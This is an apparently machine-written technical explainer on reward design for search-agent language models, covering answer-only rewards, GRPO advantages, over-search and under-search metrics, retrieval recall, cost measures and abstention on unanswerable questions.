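# Reward design for language models that search: efficiency penalties and query quality

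## How a language model is trained to search

A search agent is a language model that can call a search tool, read the results and search again before it answers. Without the tool, a model has to answer closed-book, from what it memorised in training, which is unreliable for recent or obscure facts. An older remedy, retrieval-augmented generation, searches once using the question unchanged and adds the results to the model's input. This works when a single passage holds the answer, but works badly when the question refers to a fact indirectly. In such cases, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, the second query often has to name something that the model can learn only from the first results.

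Early search agents relied on hand-written prompts or on examples to imitate, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Many developers have since moved to reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a rule gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest reward depends only on the final answer, but developers often add criteria such as fewer searches, fewer steps or more varied queries.

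### One question through the loop

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete trajectory, which is the record of one attempt, with its reasoning, queries, search results and final answer. The question is "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" Answering it requires two linked facts, called hops: who the singer is and where she was born.

The model writes a line of reasoning and then a query, "Curious fragrance information", between two markers that signal a search. The surrounding program halts the model at the closing marker, runs the query and adds the returned passages to the model's context. One of them names Britney Spears. The model then writes a second query, "Britney Spears birthplace", and gets a passage that gives her birthplace as McComb, Mississippi. This is enough to answer the question, but the model runs a third search,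 "McComb, Mississippi location", before answering correctly.

A step is one round of reasoning followed by one action, usually a search. The model repeats these steps until it writes an answer or reaches its limit, which Jin and colleagues set at four actions.

A reward can shape three decisions in this loop: whether to search, what to ask and when to stop. (Lin and colleagues divide things a little differently. They put whether and when to search under one heading and add the use of the retrieved evidence as a decision of its own. Stopping gets its own place here because so many efficiency criteria bear on it.) Jin and colleagues' examples show all three going wrong:

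- **Whether to search.** The same base model, after reinforcement learning without a search engine, guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston". A search agent that skips a search it needs makes the same kind of mistake, called under-search.
- **What to ask.** On a question about a film with the actors Steve Cochran and Ray Teal, the search agent submitted an identical query twice in a row, got the same passage both times, and ended up naming the wrong director.
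- **When to stop.** The third search in the fragrance example added nothing to the answer. Jin and colleagues describe it as self-verification. It also fits the definition of over-search, which includes searching on after the evidence is sufficient, and one trajectory cannot settle which description is better.

### Scoring only the answer

Search-R1 is the standard example of training with an answer-only reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Its reward is exact match, which is 1 if the model's answer is the same as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Jin and colleagues add no bonus for good formatting, no credit for finding the right passage and no penalty for searching.

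The experiments used Qwen2.5 models, an open family from Alibaba, with 3 and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B). The search engine returned three passages per query from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Averaged over seven test sets, the 7B model reached an exact-match score of 0.431, against 0.304 for retrieval-augmented generation with a single search and 0.276 for reinforcement learning without search. So a reward with no information about searching can still teach a model to search usefully, and this result is the baseline for judging any added criterion.

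Exact match is a crude measure, though, and defensible answers can fail it. When asked for the title of Weezer's debut album, the agent found a passage describing a self-titled album often called "The Blue Album" and answered "Weezer". This scored 0 because the reference answer was "The Blue Album".

The usual alternative is F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Precision *P* is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, recall *R* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and

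F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

For the fragrance question, "McComb" alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, so it scores 2/3 under F1 and 0 under exact match. "Weezer" scores 0 under both. Developers modify the F1 reward in different ways. In *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward is the F1 score if it is at least 0.3 and zero otherwise. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a reward that gives the F1 score only to output in the required format.

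The evidence on whether to train on F1 or exact match conflicts. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found that a 7B model trained on F1 ended up with a lower average exact match (0.391) than one trained on exact match (0.422). The F1 model had drifted into giving no answer, which scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. They then subtracted 0.1 when the model ran no search and 0.1 when it gave no answer, and the F1 model recovered to 0.429. Because they introduced the two penalties together, the result does not show which one caused the recovery, but it was probably the penalty for not answering, since that was how the model had been failing.

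Jayadas and colleagues got the opposite ranking on a model with 0.8 billion parameters. Exact match came last with each of three random seeds, averaging 0.271 against 0.305 for F1 and 0.307 for F1 with a small reward for well-formed wrong answers. They acknowledge that only one of the per-seed gaps was clearly larger than the noise from picking each run's best checkpoint. Exact match also partly caught up in the longest run. Neither result supports a general rule about F1, but both mean that a study of search penalties has to keep the answer score fixed, or its comparison mixes two changes.

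A trajectory contains both the model's own text and the passages that the search engine returned. Training raises or lowers the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word), so training on the whole trajectory would also teach the model to reproduce the retrieved Wikipedia text. Nearly every recipe therefore masks the retrieved tokens, which means leaving them out of the training loss. When Jin and colleagues trained the 7B model without the mask, its average score was 0.343, compared with 0.431 with the mask. Masked passages still affect training, but only through what the model writes after reading them.

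### The seven usual test sets

Search-R1 popularised a suite of seven question sets that later work still uses. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) reports on all seven, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) uses the 3B Search-R1 agent as its baseline. The hop counts below come from Jayadas and colleagues. The scores are Jin and colleagues' exact-match results at 7B. "Closed-book" is the instruction-tuned model answering directly, and "Search-R1" is the base model after training.

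| Test set | Kind of question | Hops | Closed-book | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | Real queries from Google users | 1 | 0.134 | 0.480 |
| TriviaQA | Quiz questions | 1 | 0.408 | 0.638 |
| PopQA | Facts about famous and obscure entities | 1 | 0.140 | 0.457 |
| HotpotQA | Questions that link two Wikipedia articles | 2 | 0.183 | 0.433 |
| Bamboogle | A small set of two-hop questions | 2 | 0.120 | 0.432 |
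| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Questions built from Wikipedia and Wikidata | 2–4 | 0.250 | 0.382 |
| MuSiQue | Chains composed of single-hop questions | 2–4 | 0.031 | 0.196 |

One good search should normally be enough for NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA. The other four are multi-hop sets, where a model usually needs at least two searches unless it already knows part of the chain. The closed-book column shows that the untrained model already answers about 41% of TriviaQA correctly, so an agent could skip many searches there with little loss of accuracy. On MuSiQue it answers only 3% correctly, so skipping searches would severely hurt accuracy. An average search count over all seven sets doesn't show this difference.

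Bamboogle has only 125 questions, while the 2WikiMultiHopQA evaluation set has 12,576, yet the usual average over seven benchmarks weights the two equally. At a score near 0.43, the standard error on 125 questions is about 4.4 percentage points, so small differences on Bamboogle are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### From rewards to training updates

Most of the methods that matter here turn rewards into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. GRPO scores each trajectory against others sampled for the same question. If a group has *G* trajectories with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of trajectory *i* is

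*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update makes a trajectory more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. GRPO also clips the size of each update and penalises drift from the starting model.

Suppose the model attempts the fragrance question four times. Trajectory A runs the two necessary searches. B runs those two and the redundant third. C answers from memory. D finds Britney Spears with its first query, then stops and names the town where she grew up.

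| Trajectory | Searches | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | McComb, Mississippi | 1 | +1 |
| B | 3 | McComb, Mississippi | 1 | +1 |
| C | 0 | Houston | 0 | −1 |
| D | 1 | Kentwood, Louisiana | 0 | −1 |

The mean of 1, 1, 0 and 0 is 0.5. Every reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. (Some software divides by *G* − 1 when it computes the standard deviation, which gives 0.58 and advantages of ±0.87; *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

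A and B get the same advantage, although B wasted a search. D gets the same negative advantage as C, although D's first query was exactly right. Standard GRPO applies a trajectory's advantage to every token the model wrote in it, so it does not separate good steps from bad ones within a trajectory, as *SearchEyes* (2026) observes. Here, training would reinforce B's redundant query and discourage D's useful one. Some of this averages out over thousands of questions, because useful queries appear more often in correct trajectories, but learning this way is slow and noisy. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives this difficulty of assigning credit as the reason for adding signals from intermediate retrieval steps.

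If all four trajectories earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, whether the answers were all right or all wrong. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that this limited their small model's exact match score, since most groups of trajectories probably contained no correct answer, but they did not log the data needed to confirm it.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the rewards. If a group has four correct answers and two of them lose 0.1 for extra searches, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. Within that group, a deduction that looks like a small tie-breaker affects training as strongly as the difference between right and wrong did in the table above.

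Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the default in Search-R1, instead trains a second network to predict the reward and derives the advantages from its predictions. The algorithm alone can change how much a model searches. Xu and colleagues trained 7B models on the same exact-match reward and found that they averaged 1.97 searches per question with PPO, 1.44 with GRPO and 1.35 with REINFORCE, an older and simpler method. On the single-hop sets, PPO and REINFORCE both scored 0.520, but REINFORCE used about half as many searches (1.02 against 1.96), without any penalty on searching. If a new method searches less than a PPO-trained Search-R1, some of the reduction may therefore come from its choice of algorithm. Model size also matters. Every 3B model in the same experiments ended up making exactly one search per question, even on the multi-hop sets.

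An answer-only reward also doesn't consistently raise or lower the number of searches. Jin and colleagues saw it rise as their 7B model trained. Jayadas and colleagues saw it fall from 6.6 to 3.4 per question in their longest F1 run, while average exact match rose from 0.092 to 0.352. They suspect a hidden penalty, because their set-up cut off any trajectory at 8,192 tokens and scored it 0 if it hit the limit before answering.

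### Reward terms and training filters

A developer who wants a model to make fewer searches or more varied queries can train for this in two ways. One is to add a term to the reward, such as an efficiency penalty that grows with the number of searches. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that reward only format and accuracy from a growing group with rewards along several dimensions. The other way is to filter the training examples through rejection sampling, in which the developer samples many trajectories, keeps some of them, such as the correct ones with the fewest steps, and fine-tunes the model to imitate those.

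Under GRPO, a below-average trajectory gets a negative advantage, so training pushes the model away from it, whereas a filter discards trajectories that fail its criterion. Both methods select on something that is easy to count, but the count is ambiguous. An agent that drops the redundant third search on the fragrance question has improved, but one that answers "Houston" without searching has lowered its count even further. Does selecting for few steps or varied queries teach a model to write better queries, so that it needs fewer searches, or only to stop searching?

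## Measuring unnecessary searches, missing searches and query quality

A model's search count can fall because its queries have improved or because it has merely stopped searching, so a developer needs several other measurements to tell which. The developer needs to take them before changing the reward to have a baseline for later figures.

### Counting searches

The mean search count is the number of searches divided by the number of questions. Papers probably report it so often because any training log already contains it. They differ in what they count as a search, though. In *Making Search Agents Faster and Smarter*, a report for the company Contextual AI, Bashir and Agrawal count the model's decisions to search, each of which can include several queries. An agent trained to lower that number could put more queries into each call, so counting queries is safer.

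The mean also doesn't show how searches are distributed across questions. Xu and colleagues' 3B models searched exactly once on every question, which gives a mean of 1.0. A model that skips the search on half the questions and searches twice on the rest has the same mean, but it varies the number of searches by question, whether well or badly.

The no-search share measures how often a model chooses not to search. It is the number of trajectories with no query divided by the number of questions, and it is most useful alongside the accuracy on the questions answered without searching. If the share rises from 10% to 40% and the model gets 90% of those questions right, it has probably learned to recognize what it already knows. If it gets 30% right, it may be guessing, or searching may not have helped with those questions. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing whether a search was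 needed, which the share doesn't measure.

### Was the search needed?

The most direct way to test whether a question needs search is to run it with search disabled. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SAAS*, a training method that penalises unneeded searches. They ran each training question four times without search and four times with it. They labelled a question as not needing search if at least two of the runs without search were correct, and as needing search if all four of those runs failed and at least one run with search succeeded. They left all other questions undetermined, including those on which all eight runs failed.

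With only four runs, the label depends partly on luck. If the model answers a question correctly from memory 30% of the time, the question will pass the two-out-of-four threshold about 35% of the time, and all four runs will fail about 24% of the time. Yes-or-no questions are worse, since random guessing passes the threshold 69% of the time. For evaluation, as opposed to training, it is worth using more runs and a stricter threshold.

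The label also depends on the model and can change as the model trains. During one of Tang and colleagues' training runs, the share of questions that the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Scoring the trained model with labels made from the base model would therefore count some skipped searches as mistakes, even though the trained model no longer needed them.

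Disabling search shows only whether a model needs to start searching. To find when it should stop, the developer can ask for an answer after each retrieval, as Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) did in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. They took each question that a model had handled correctly with *k* searches and made the model answer again using only the results of the first *t* searches, for each *t* from *k* down to 0. The number of searches needed, *k*\*, is the smallest *t* that still gives a correct response, so the excess is *k* − *k*\*.

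Six models averaged 0.620 searches per question, but needed only 0.364. Xie and colleagues report this as 70.5% more searches than necessary. The percentage ranged from 43.0% for Mistral-Small-24B to 84.9% for Llama-3.3-70B. The average excess was only about a quarter of a search per question, because these models often answered without searching.

This method covers only correct responses, so it omits the searches the model made on questions it got wrong. It cannot detect under-search, because *k*\* can never be larger than *k*. It also requires a lot of compute, because each question needs several extra answers.

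Another way to estimate how many searches a question needs is to take the fewest used in any correct attempt at it. This takes less compute because GRPO already samples the attempts. *Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses this minimum to approximate the optimal number of calls. However, one lucky guess without searching sets the minimum to zero.

All these tests use hindsight to determine whether a search was needed, but the model has to decide beforehand. Suppose a model recalls some type of fact correctly 70% of the time, and a search would raise that to 95%. If searches take little time and compute, the model should search every time, but 70% of those searches will count as unnecessary because it would have answered correctly without them. An over-search rate of zero is therefore the wrong target unless the model can predict which of its memories are reliable.

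### Over-search and under-search rates

Once each question has a label, the model's behaviour falls into four cells:

| | The model searched | The model did not search |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable from memory** | Over-search | Search rightly skipped |
| **Needs a search** | Search rightly made | Under-search |

The question-level over-search ratio is the fraction of questions the model could have answered from memory but searched on anyway (the top-left cell divided by the top-row total). The matching under-search rate is the fraction of questions it could not have answered from memory but did not search on (the bottom-right cell divided by the bottom-row total). Dividing by row totals matters because row sizes vary greatly between test sets. A large share of TriviaQA questions belongs in the top row, while almost no MuSiQue questions do.

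Tang and colleagues report an over-search ratio of 100% for all three models they trained with an answer-only reward. Those models no longer searched selectively. But the ratio doesn't distinguish one search from five, and the under-search rate similarly misses cases where a model runs only some of the searches it needs. Trajectory D in the fragrance example skipped the second of its two necessary searches, but it still counts as having searched at the question level.

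Step-level measures are meant to fill these gaps, but papers define them differently. Tang and colleagues measure the share of searches that the model made after it already had sufficient evidence. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, another method for training search agents, count a step as the resolution of one sub-question, either by a search or from memory. Their rates are

over-search rate = search steps flagged as unnecessary / all search steps

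under-search rate = non-search steps flagged as wrong / all non-search steps.

One method checks for unnecessary searches by giving the model each search query as a standalone question, with no search results. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, then compares that answer with the conclusion the agent drew from the search. If the two agree, the search counts as unnecessary. To check for missing searches, GPT-5 mini judges whether the reasoning and conclusion of each non-search step are correct. If they are not, the method assumes that the agent should have searched.

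The definition of an unnecessary search can greatly change the measured rate. The best HiPRAG model has an over-search rate of 2.3% in Wu and colleagues' own evaluation. Tang and colleagues tested a HiPRAG model of the same size and found that 19.5% of its searches were redundant, and that it searched on 100% of the questions it could have answered from memory. The two groups may not have used the same checkpoint, but much of the gap probably comes from their different definitions. Wu and colleagues test whether the model already knew the answer to the query, while Tang and colleagues test whether it had already found enough information.

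Both measures miss some wasted searches. The agent that repeated its query about a film presumably couldn't have answered that query from memory, and it never had sufficient evidence, so neither measure would normally flag the repeat, even though it was clearly wasted.

Wu and colleagues' under-search rate is a share of non-search steps, not of questions. Their models trained without the search-related bonus had rates between 34% and 58%. An error of logic counts as under-search even if no search would have fixed it. Steps that are correct but incomplete are left out, because Wu and colleagues thought that penalising them would push the agent towards over-search. An agent that stops one hop short may therefore leave no step for the verifier to flag.

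Any evaluation should report both the over-search rate and the under-search rate, since lowering one can raise the other. When Wu and colleagues trained a model to reduce over-search alone, its over-search rate fell from 6.1% to 4.9%, but its under-search rate rose from 47.5% to 52.7%.

### Correct answers per search and per token

It is tempting to fold accuracy and cost into a single number. Wang and colleagues propose tool productivity, which is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of tool calls. Suppose two models attempt the same 100 questions:

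| | Correct answers | Searches | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 150 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 45 | 50 | 0.90 |

Model B's ratio of correct answers to searches is more than twice as high, although it answers 15 fewer questions correctly. Its ratio is higher because the first few searches usually help most, and because correct answers from memory add to the numerator without adding to the denominator. The ratio is undefined for a model that never searches, since the denominator is zero.

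Real models can also gain search productivity while losing accuracy. On Natural Questions, Wang and colleagues' 3B Search-R1 baseline scored 0.403 on exact match with 1.738 searches per question, a productivity (score divided by searches) of 0.232. After PPO training with their efficiency reward, it scored 0.355 with 1.010 searches. Productivity rose by half, to 0.351, while accuracy fell by almost five percentage points.

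A better comparison uses the differences. Model A made 100 more searches than B and got 15 more answers right, or about seven searches for each extra correct answer. In Wang and colleagues' case the figure is about 15. Whether one more correct answer is worth 15 searches depends on what the searches cost and what a wrong answer costs, and the developer can at least argue about that openly. The ratio settles the matter without anyone noticing. (The figure is only a rough exchange rate, since two models may differ in more than how often they search.)

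Xie and colleagues include more kinds of cost. Their measure, Tokens Per Correctness (TPC), is the total cost of all questions divided by the number of correct responses, where lower is better. The cost of one question is

cost = *g* + 0.25*x* + 500*s*,

where *g* is the number of tokens the model writes, *x* is the number it reads, including the retrieved passages, and *s* is the number of searches. The weights are supposed to reflect market prices, with the price of one written token as the unit.

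TPC's weight on searches, which counts one search as 500 output tokens, looks like a mistake. Xie and colleagues quote $0.60 per million output tokens and $5 per thousand searches, so one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. Developers who adopt TPC should use their own prices and should not treat the published values as monetary costs.

TPC has the same flaw as tool productivity. Suppose models A and B both write 200 tokens per question, but A reads 1,200 tokens and B reads 600. A's cost is 200 + 300 + 750 = 1,250 per question, for a TPC of about 2,080. B's cost is 200 + 150 + 250 = 600, for a TPC of about 1,330, so B again gets the better score. In Xie and colleagues' main results, Hermes3-3B without search has the lowest TPC (133) and also the lowest answer accuracy (35.0%). TPC can also fall for reasons unrelated to searching, such as shorter reasoning. It is a fine measure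 of cost among models with about the same accuracy, but it should never be the only measure used.

### Did the queries find anything?

Retrieval recall, unlike the measures so far, assesses what the queries returned. To compute it, the developer needs questions with labelled documents, meaning the ones that contain the facts required for the answer. Recall is the share of these documents that the queries returned. Suppose the labelled documents for the fragrance question are a page about the perfume and a page about Britney Spears. The query "Curious fragrance information" returns the perfume page, so recall is 1/2. The query "Britney Spears birthplace" returns the other page and brings recall for the whole trajectory to 1.

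Recall rises if the search engine returns ten passages per query instead of three, even if the queries don't change, so the number of passages has to stay fixed when comparing query quality. Labels are also incomplete, so an agent that finds a person's birthplace in an unlabelled interview gets no credit for it. Where a test set has no labelled documents, a common substitute is to check whether the retrieved text contains the answer. However, this check gives no credit for finding intermediate information, such as a page about a perfume that tells the agent whose birthplace to look up.

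Ranking scores also take account of how high the useful passages appear. The usual one is nDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. With documents that are either relevant or not, each relevant one at rank *i* contributes 1/log₂(*i* + 1), and the total is divided by the best total possible:

nDCG = Σ [1/log₂(*i* + 1) over the relevant documents returned] / (the same sum for a perfect ranking).

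A relevant passage contributes 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.5 at rank 3. If the perfume page comes first, the query scores 1 / (1 + 0.63) = 0.61. The query loses almost 40% of the score even though it found the right page for its own hop, because the formula also counts the page for the second hop as relevant. Scoring each query only against the documents for its own hop would fix this, but few test sets label hops separately. Order also matters less to an agent than to a person scanning a page of links, since the agent usually receives every returned passage in its context.

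Both scores, when computed for each search separately, give a repeated query full credit again. Counting only new evidence, the share of labelled documents that a query returns for the first time in the trajectory, avoids this. The three fragrance queries then score 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the repeated film query scores 0 on its second appearance whatever it retrieved on its first. These values add up to the recall of the whole trajectory. This measure comes closest to showing whether a model has learned to write better queries. If training reduces the number of searches and total recall holds steady, the remaining queries each find more new evidence on average. If total recall falls, the model is missing evidence it used to find. A query that scores 0 can still be useful, for example by ruling out a wrong candidate.

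Bashir and Agrawal measure how quickly an agent finds relevant documents. They record the fraction found so far after every 10,000 tokens of context, and the score is the area under the resulting curve. An agent that finds three of five documents in the first 10,000 tokens, a fourth by 20,000 and the last by 30,000 gets the values 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. An agent that finds the same documents later scores lower. They count tokens instead of turns because one turn can contain several queries.

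An agent that finds evidence sooner does not always answer more accurately. In Bashir and Agrawal's tests, a trained agent with a weak search tool scored slightly higher for finding evidence early than an untrained agent with the strongest tool tested (0.340 against 0.332), but its accuracy was slightly lower (50.1% against 51.6%).

### Similarity between queries and model judges

Without labelled documents, a developer can still measure how much the queries in a trajectory differ. One way is by words. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct words that two queries share by the number of distinct words in either:

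*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

The other way is by meaning. An embedding model turns each query into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity:

cos(**a**, **b**) = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|).

Query diversity is then 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of queries in the trajectory. A trajectory with fewer than two queries has no pairs, so evaluators have to state how they handle such trajectories.

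Word overlap misses paraphrases, which embeddings usually catch, but embeddings can rate two queries about the same person as almost identical even when one asks for a birthplace and the other for a date of death. More importantly, neither measure uses what the search returned. "Britney Spears birthplace" and "McComb, Mississippi location" share no words, so word overlap rates them as maximally diverse, although the second query was redundant. These measures are good at detecting near-copies, but a high diversity score is very little evidence that every search was needed.

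The developer can also give a model judge the question, the evidence so far and the new query, and ask whether the query targets the missing fact. This works without labels and can recognise a useful paraphrase. But the judge has no information about what the search index contains, so it can rate a well-phrased query highly even if the query returns nothing.

Judges also make mistakes, and agreement between judges can hide them. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to decide whether a response declined to answer. Three judge models agreed with one another 92.3% of the time on average, but a human annotator who checked 100 responses agreed with GPT-4o-mini on only 84. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini labelled the response a refusal and the human did not, so it overcounted refusals by a net of about four in a hundred. When two models are compared, this error cancels out only if it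 is the same for both. Labelling a sample of each model's responses by hand is therefore worthwhile before trusting a judge on a difference of a few points.

### The search engine's part in query quality

How good a query is depends on the search engine. A keyword engine, which typically uses the BM25 formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. It suits short queries with exact names. Including "birthplace" in the query doesn't raise the score of a page that says only "born in McComb". A dense engine, such as the one in most Search-R1 experiments, compares embeddings, so it can match "birthplace" to "born in", but it may confuse an unusual name or model number with similar ones. A live web engine combines many signals and often applies its own interpretation of the query. Its results also change over time, so the same query can score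 differently a month later.

Bashir and Agrawal measured the quality of single searches on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Their dense engine scored 0.203 on nDCG over the top five results. Adding keyword matching raised this to 0.226, and removing the reranker, a second model that re-sorts the candidates, cut it to 0.089. They then gave one untrained agent three versions of the search tool, and it answered 45.5%, 50.0% and 51.6% of the questions correctly. Accuracy therefore rose by six points without any change to the agent or its weights, though these are a vendor's own results.

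Xie and colleagues found an even larger effect on apparent waste when they changed only the search corpus, from an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia to a noisy collection of web pages with Wikipedia removed. Average TPC over the same six models rose from 733 to 2,607, making them appear 3.6 times as wasteful, while answer accuracy fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%.

A before-and-after comparison needs the same engine, document collection and number of passages. It is less clear how far query-writing skill carries over to another engine. Bashir and Agrawal trained an agent with only the weakest of their three tools, and it improved with all three. This is encouraging, but the tools were variants of one system that combined dense and keyword search.

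### Searching for answers that do not exist

The seven usual test sets contain questions that are meant to have an answer. Real users also ask about things nobody knows, and there the right response is to abstain, by saying so or by asking for clarification. Xie and colleagues, who worked at Apple and Duke University, built OverSearchQA to measure this. It has 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, in three categories:

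- **Answer unknown:** "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"
- **False premise:** "How many eggs do tigers lay?"
- **Underspecified context:** "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state.

They filtered the unanswerable questions by hand and matched them with answerable ones of similar meaning and length, so a model couldn't tell the halves apart by style. They ran nine models with and without search. These included GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Kimi-K2 and several Qwen and Llama models. All nine date from 2024 or 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems. The search tool returned three passages per query from a 2025 copy of Wikipedia, and models could search up to ten times.

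| Average over nine models | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Abstention on unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| – answer unknown | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| – false premise | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| – underspecified context | 27.7% | 22.0% |
| Tokens Per Correctness | 382 | 765 |

The paper's figures for the first two changes, a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss, are relative. Search added 13.3 percentage points on answerable questions and took away 7.0 on unanswerable ones.

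In one example of the loss, GPT-4o-mini was asked to "List two dragons that cotton rat can eat". Without search, it replied that dragons are mythical. With one search, it found pages on the Australian and Chinese water dragons, which are real lizards, and offered them as dragons that eat cotton rats.

But the average overstates the harm for most models. Abstention fell from 60.8% to 27.5% for Hermes3-3B, a small model. For the other eight, the average fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2 improved by half a point. That 2.5-point drop is smaller than the judge's net error on the hand-checked sample, and Xie and colleagues do not report whether that error was the same with and without search. The evidence that search damages abstention is therefore strong for one weak model and modest for the rest.

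Averaged across the nine models, search produces more correct responses in total unless about two-thirds of the questions are unanswerable, so these results don't show that the models should have searched less overall. Xie and colleagues still treat the doubling of TPC as a sign of over-searching, because they define over-searching as any case where cost grows faster than correctness. They acknowledge that the acceptable balance between the two differs between a casual chat and a medical diagnosis.

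Their clearest evidence of waste comes from raising the search limit for a single model. With o4-mini and its built-in search tool, the average of answer and abstention accuracy was 57.4% with no searches, 59.9% with a limit of one and 60.9% with a limit of three. With a limit of 19, it was 60.1%, while TPC was roughly double its value at a limit of three (9,120 versus 4,661). These TPC values come from a different search tool, so they are not comparable with those in the table. A developer can plot the same curve for any agent to see where further searches stop improving accuracy.

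Xie and colleagues suggest that models keep searching because few documents state that something is unknown. Only 13% to 22% of the passages retrieved for unanswerable questions gave any sign that the question was flawed. Models abstained about 90% of the time or more when all the passages gave such a sign, and less than 20% of the time when none did. This correlation doesn't show that the passages caused the abstention, since an obviously absurd question probably makes both such passages and abstention more likely.

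They tried four remedies on six models, none of which involved training:

| Remedy | Correct answers | Abstention | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Prompt says the question may be unanswerable | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Prompt with examples of abstaining | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Model first judges whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Extra documents about missing information | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

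Adding ten synthetic documents per question had little effect, perhaps because they ranked too low for the models to see them. The prompts had a much larger effect. They raised abstention by 10 to 13 points and lowered scores on answerable questions by less than two points. The benchmark somewhat overstates their benefit, because half its questions are unanswerable. With the example prompt, the gain outweighs the loss only if at least 12% of questions have no answer, and in many applications the share will be smaller.

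Even so, adding one instruction cut TPC by 24% without changing the model's weights. A model trained with a new reward should therefore be compared with the original model both with and without that instruction. An evaluation should also include some unanswerable questions, because the usual test sets don't measure whether a reward has changed how often the model admits that it found nothing.

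## Penalising every search equally

The simplest efficiency penalty applies the same penalty to each search on every question. It needs no labels and no judgement about whether a search was necessary, so a developer can add it to an answer-only reward in one line of code. The penalty can take several forms, which have very different effects on hard questions.

### Charges and factors

Let *m* be the number of searches and *c* the price of one. The most direct form is a fixed charge:

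reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − *cm*.

*When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) states the general goal as accuracy minus a constant times the cost of retrieval. This penalty is ungated, meaning that it applies to a trajectory whether its answer is right or wrong. A gated penalty reduces the reward for correct answers only, usually by multiplying it by a factor such as 1 − *cm*. Wrong answers then score 0 regardless of how many searches were used.

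With *c* = 0.1, the four attempts at the fragrance question earn:

| Trajectory | Searches | Answer | Ungated charge | Gated factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 3 | Right | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | Wrong | −0.1 | 0 |

Both forms of the penalty rank A above B, as they should. But the ungated penalty also ranks D below C, even though D found the singer and C only guessed.

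A penalty can also ignore small numbers of searches. *Harness-1* (2026) describes a search agent whose turn penalty starts at 20 turns and never exceeds 0.02, so an ordinary trajectory is not penalised. By contrast, the image-and-text search agent MMSearch-R1 penalises only the first call. As replicated in *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), its rule multiplies the reward by 0.9 if the model used any tool.

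### Discounting by step

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) is a research agent that averages 23 reasoning steps per task. Its reward discounts the steps of correct trajectories. In a trajectory of *T* steps, step *i* earns

*r* × γ^(*T* − *i*),

where *r* is the reward for the final answer and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The last step keeps the full reward, and each earlier step earns a little less than the one after it.

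With γ = 0.9 and the answer counted as a step, trajectory A earns 0.81 and 0.9 for its two searches and 1 for its answer. Trajectory B earns 0.73, 0.81 and 0.9 for its three searches and 1 for its answer. The discount favours shorter trajectories by giving the same first search a higher reward in A than in B. But it doesn't specifically penalise B's redundant third search, which earns 0.9, more than either of the useful searches before it.

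Moonshot AI gives no comparison with a run that lacked the discount. *IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for the same formula, using a 30-billion-parameter model on six sets of hard research questions. The agent averaged 18.04 turns and 49.1% accuracy with the discount, and 19.13 turns and 48.3% without it. Saving about one turn in 19 without lowering average accuracy is a good result but a small one. Most of the accuracy gain came from one benchmark, and accuracy on BrowseComp fell by a point. The same agent had averaged only 16.45 turns before reinforcement learning, so the discount slowed the growth in turns but did not stop it.

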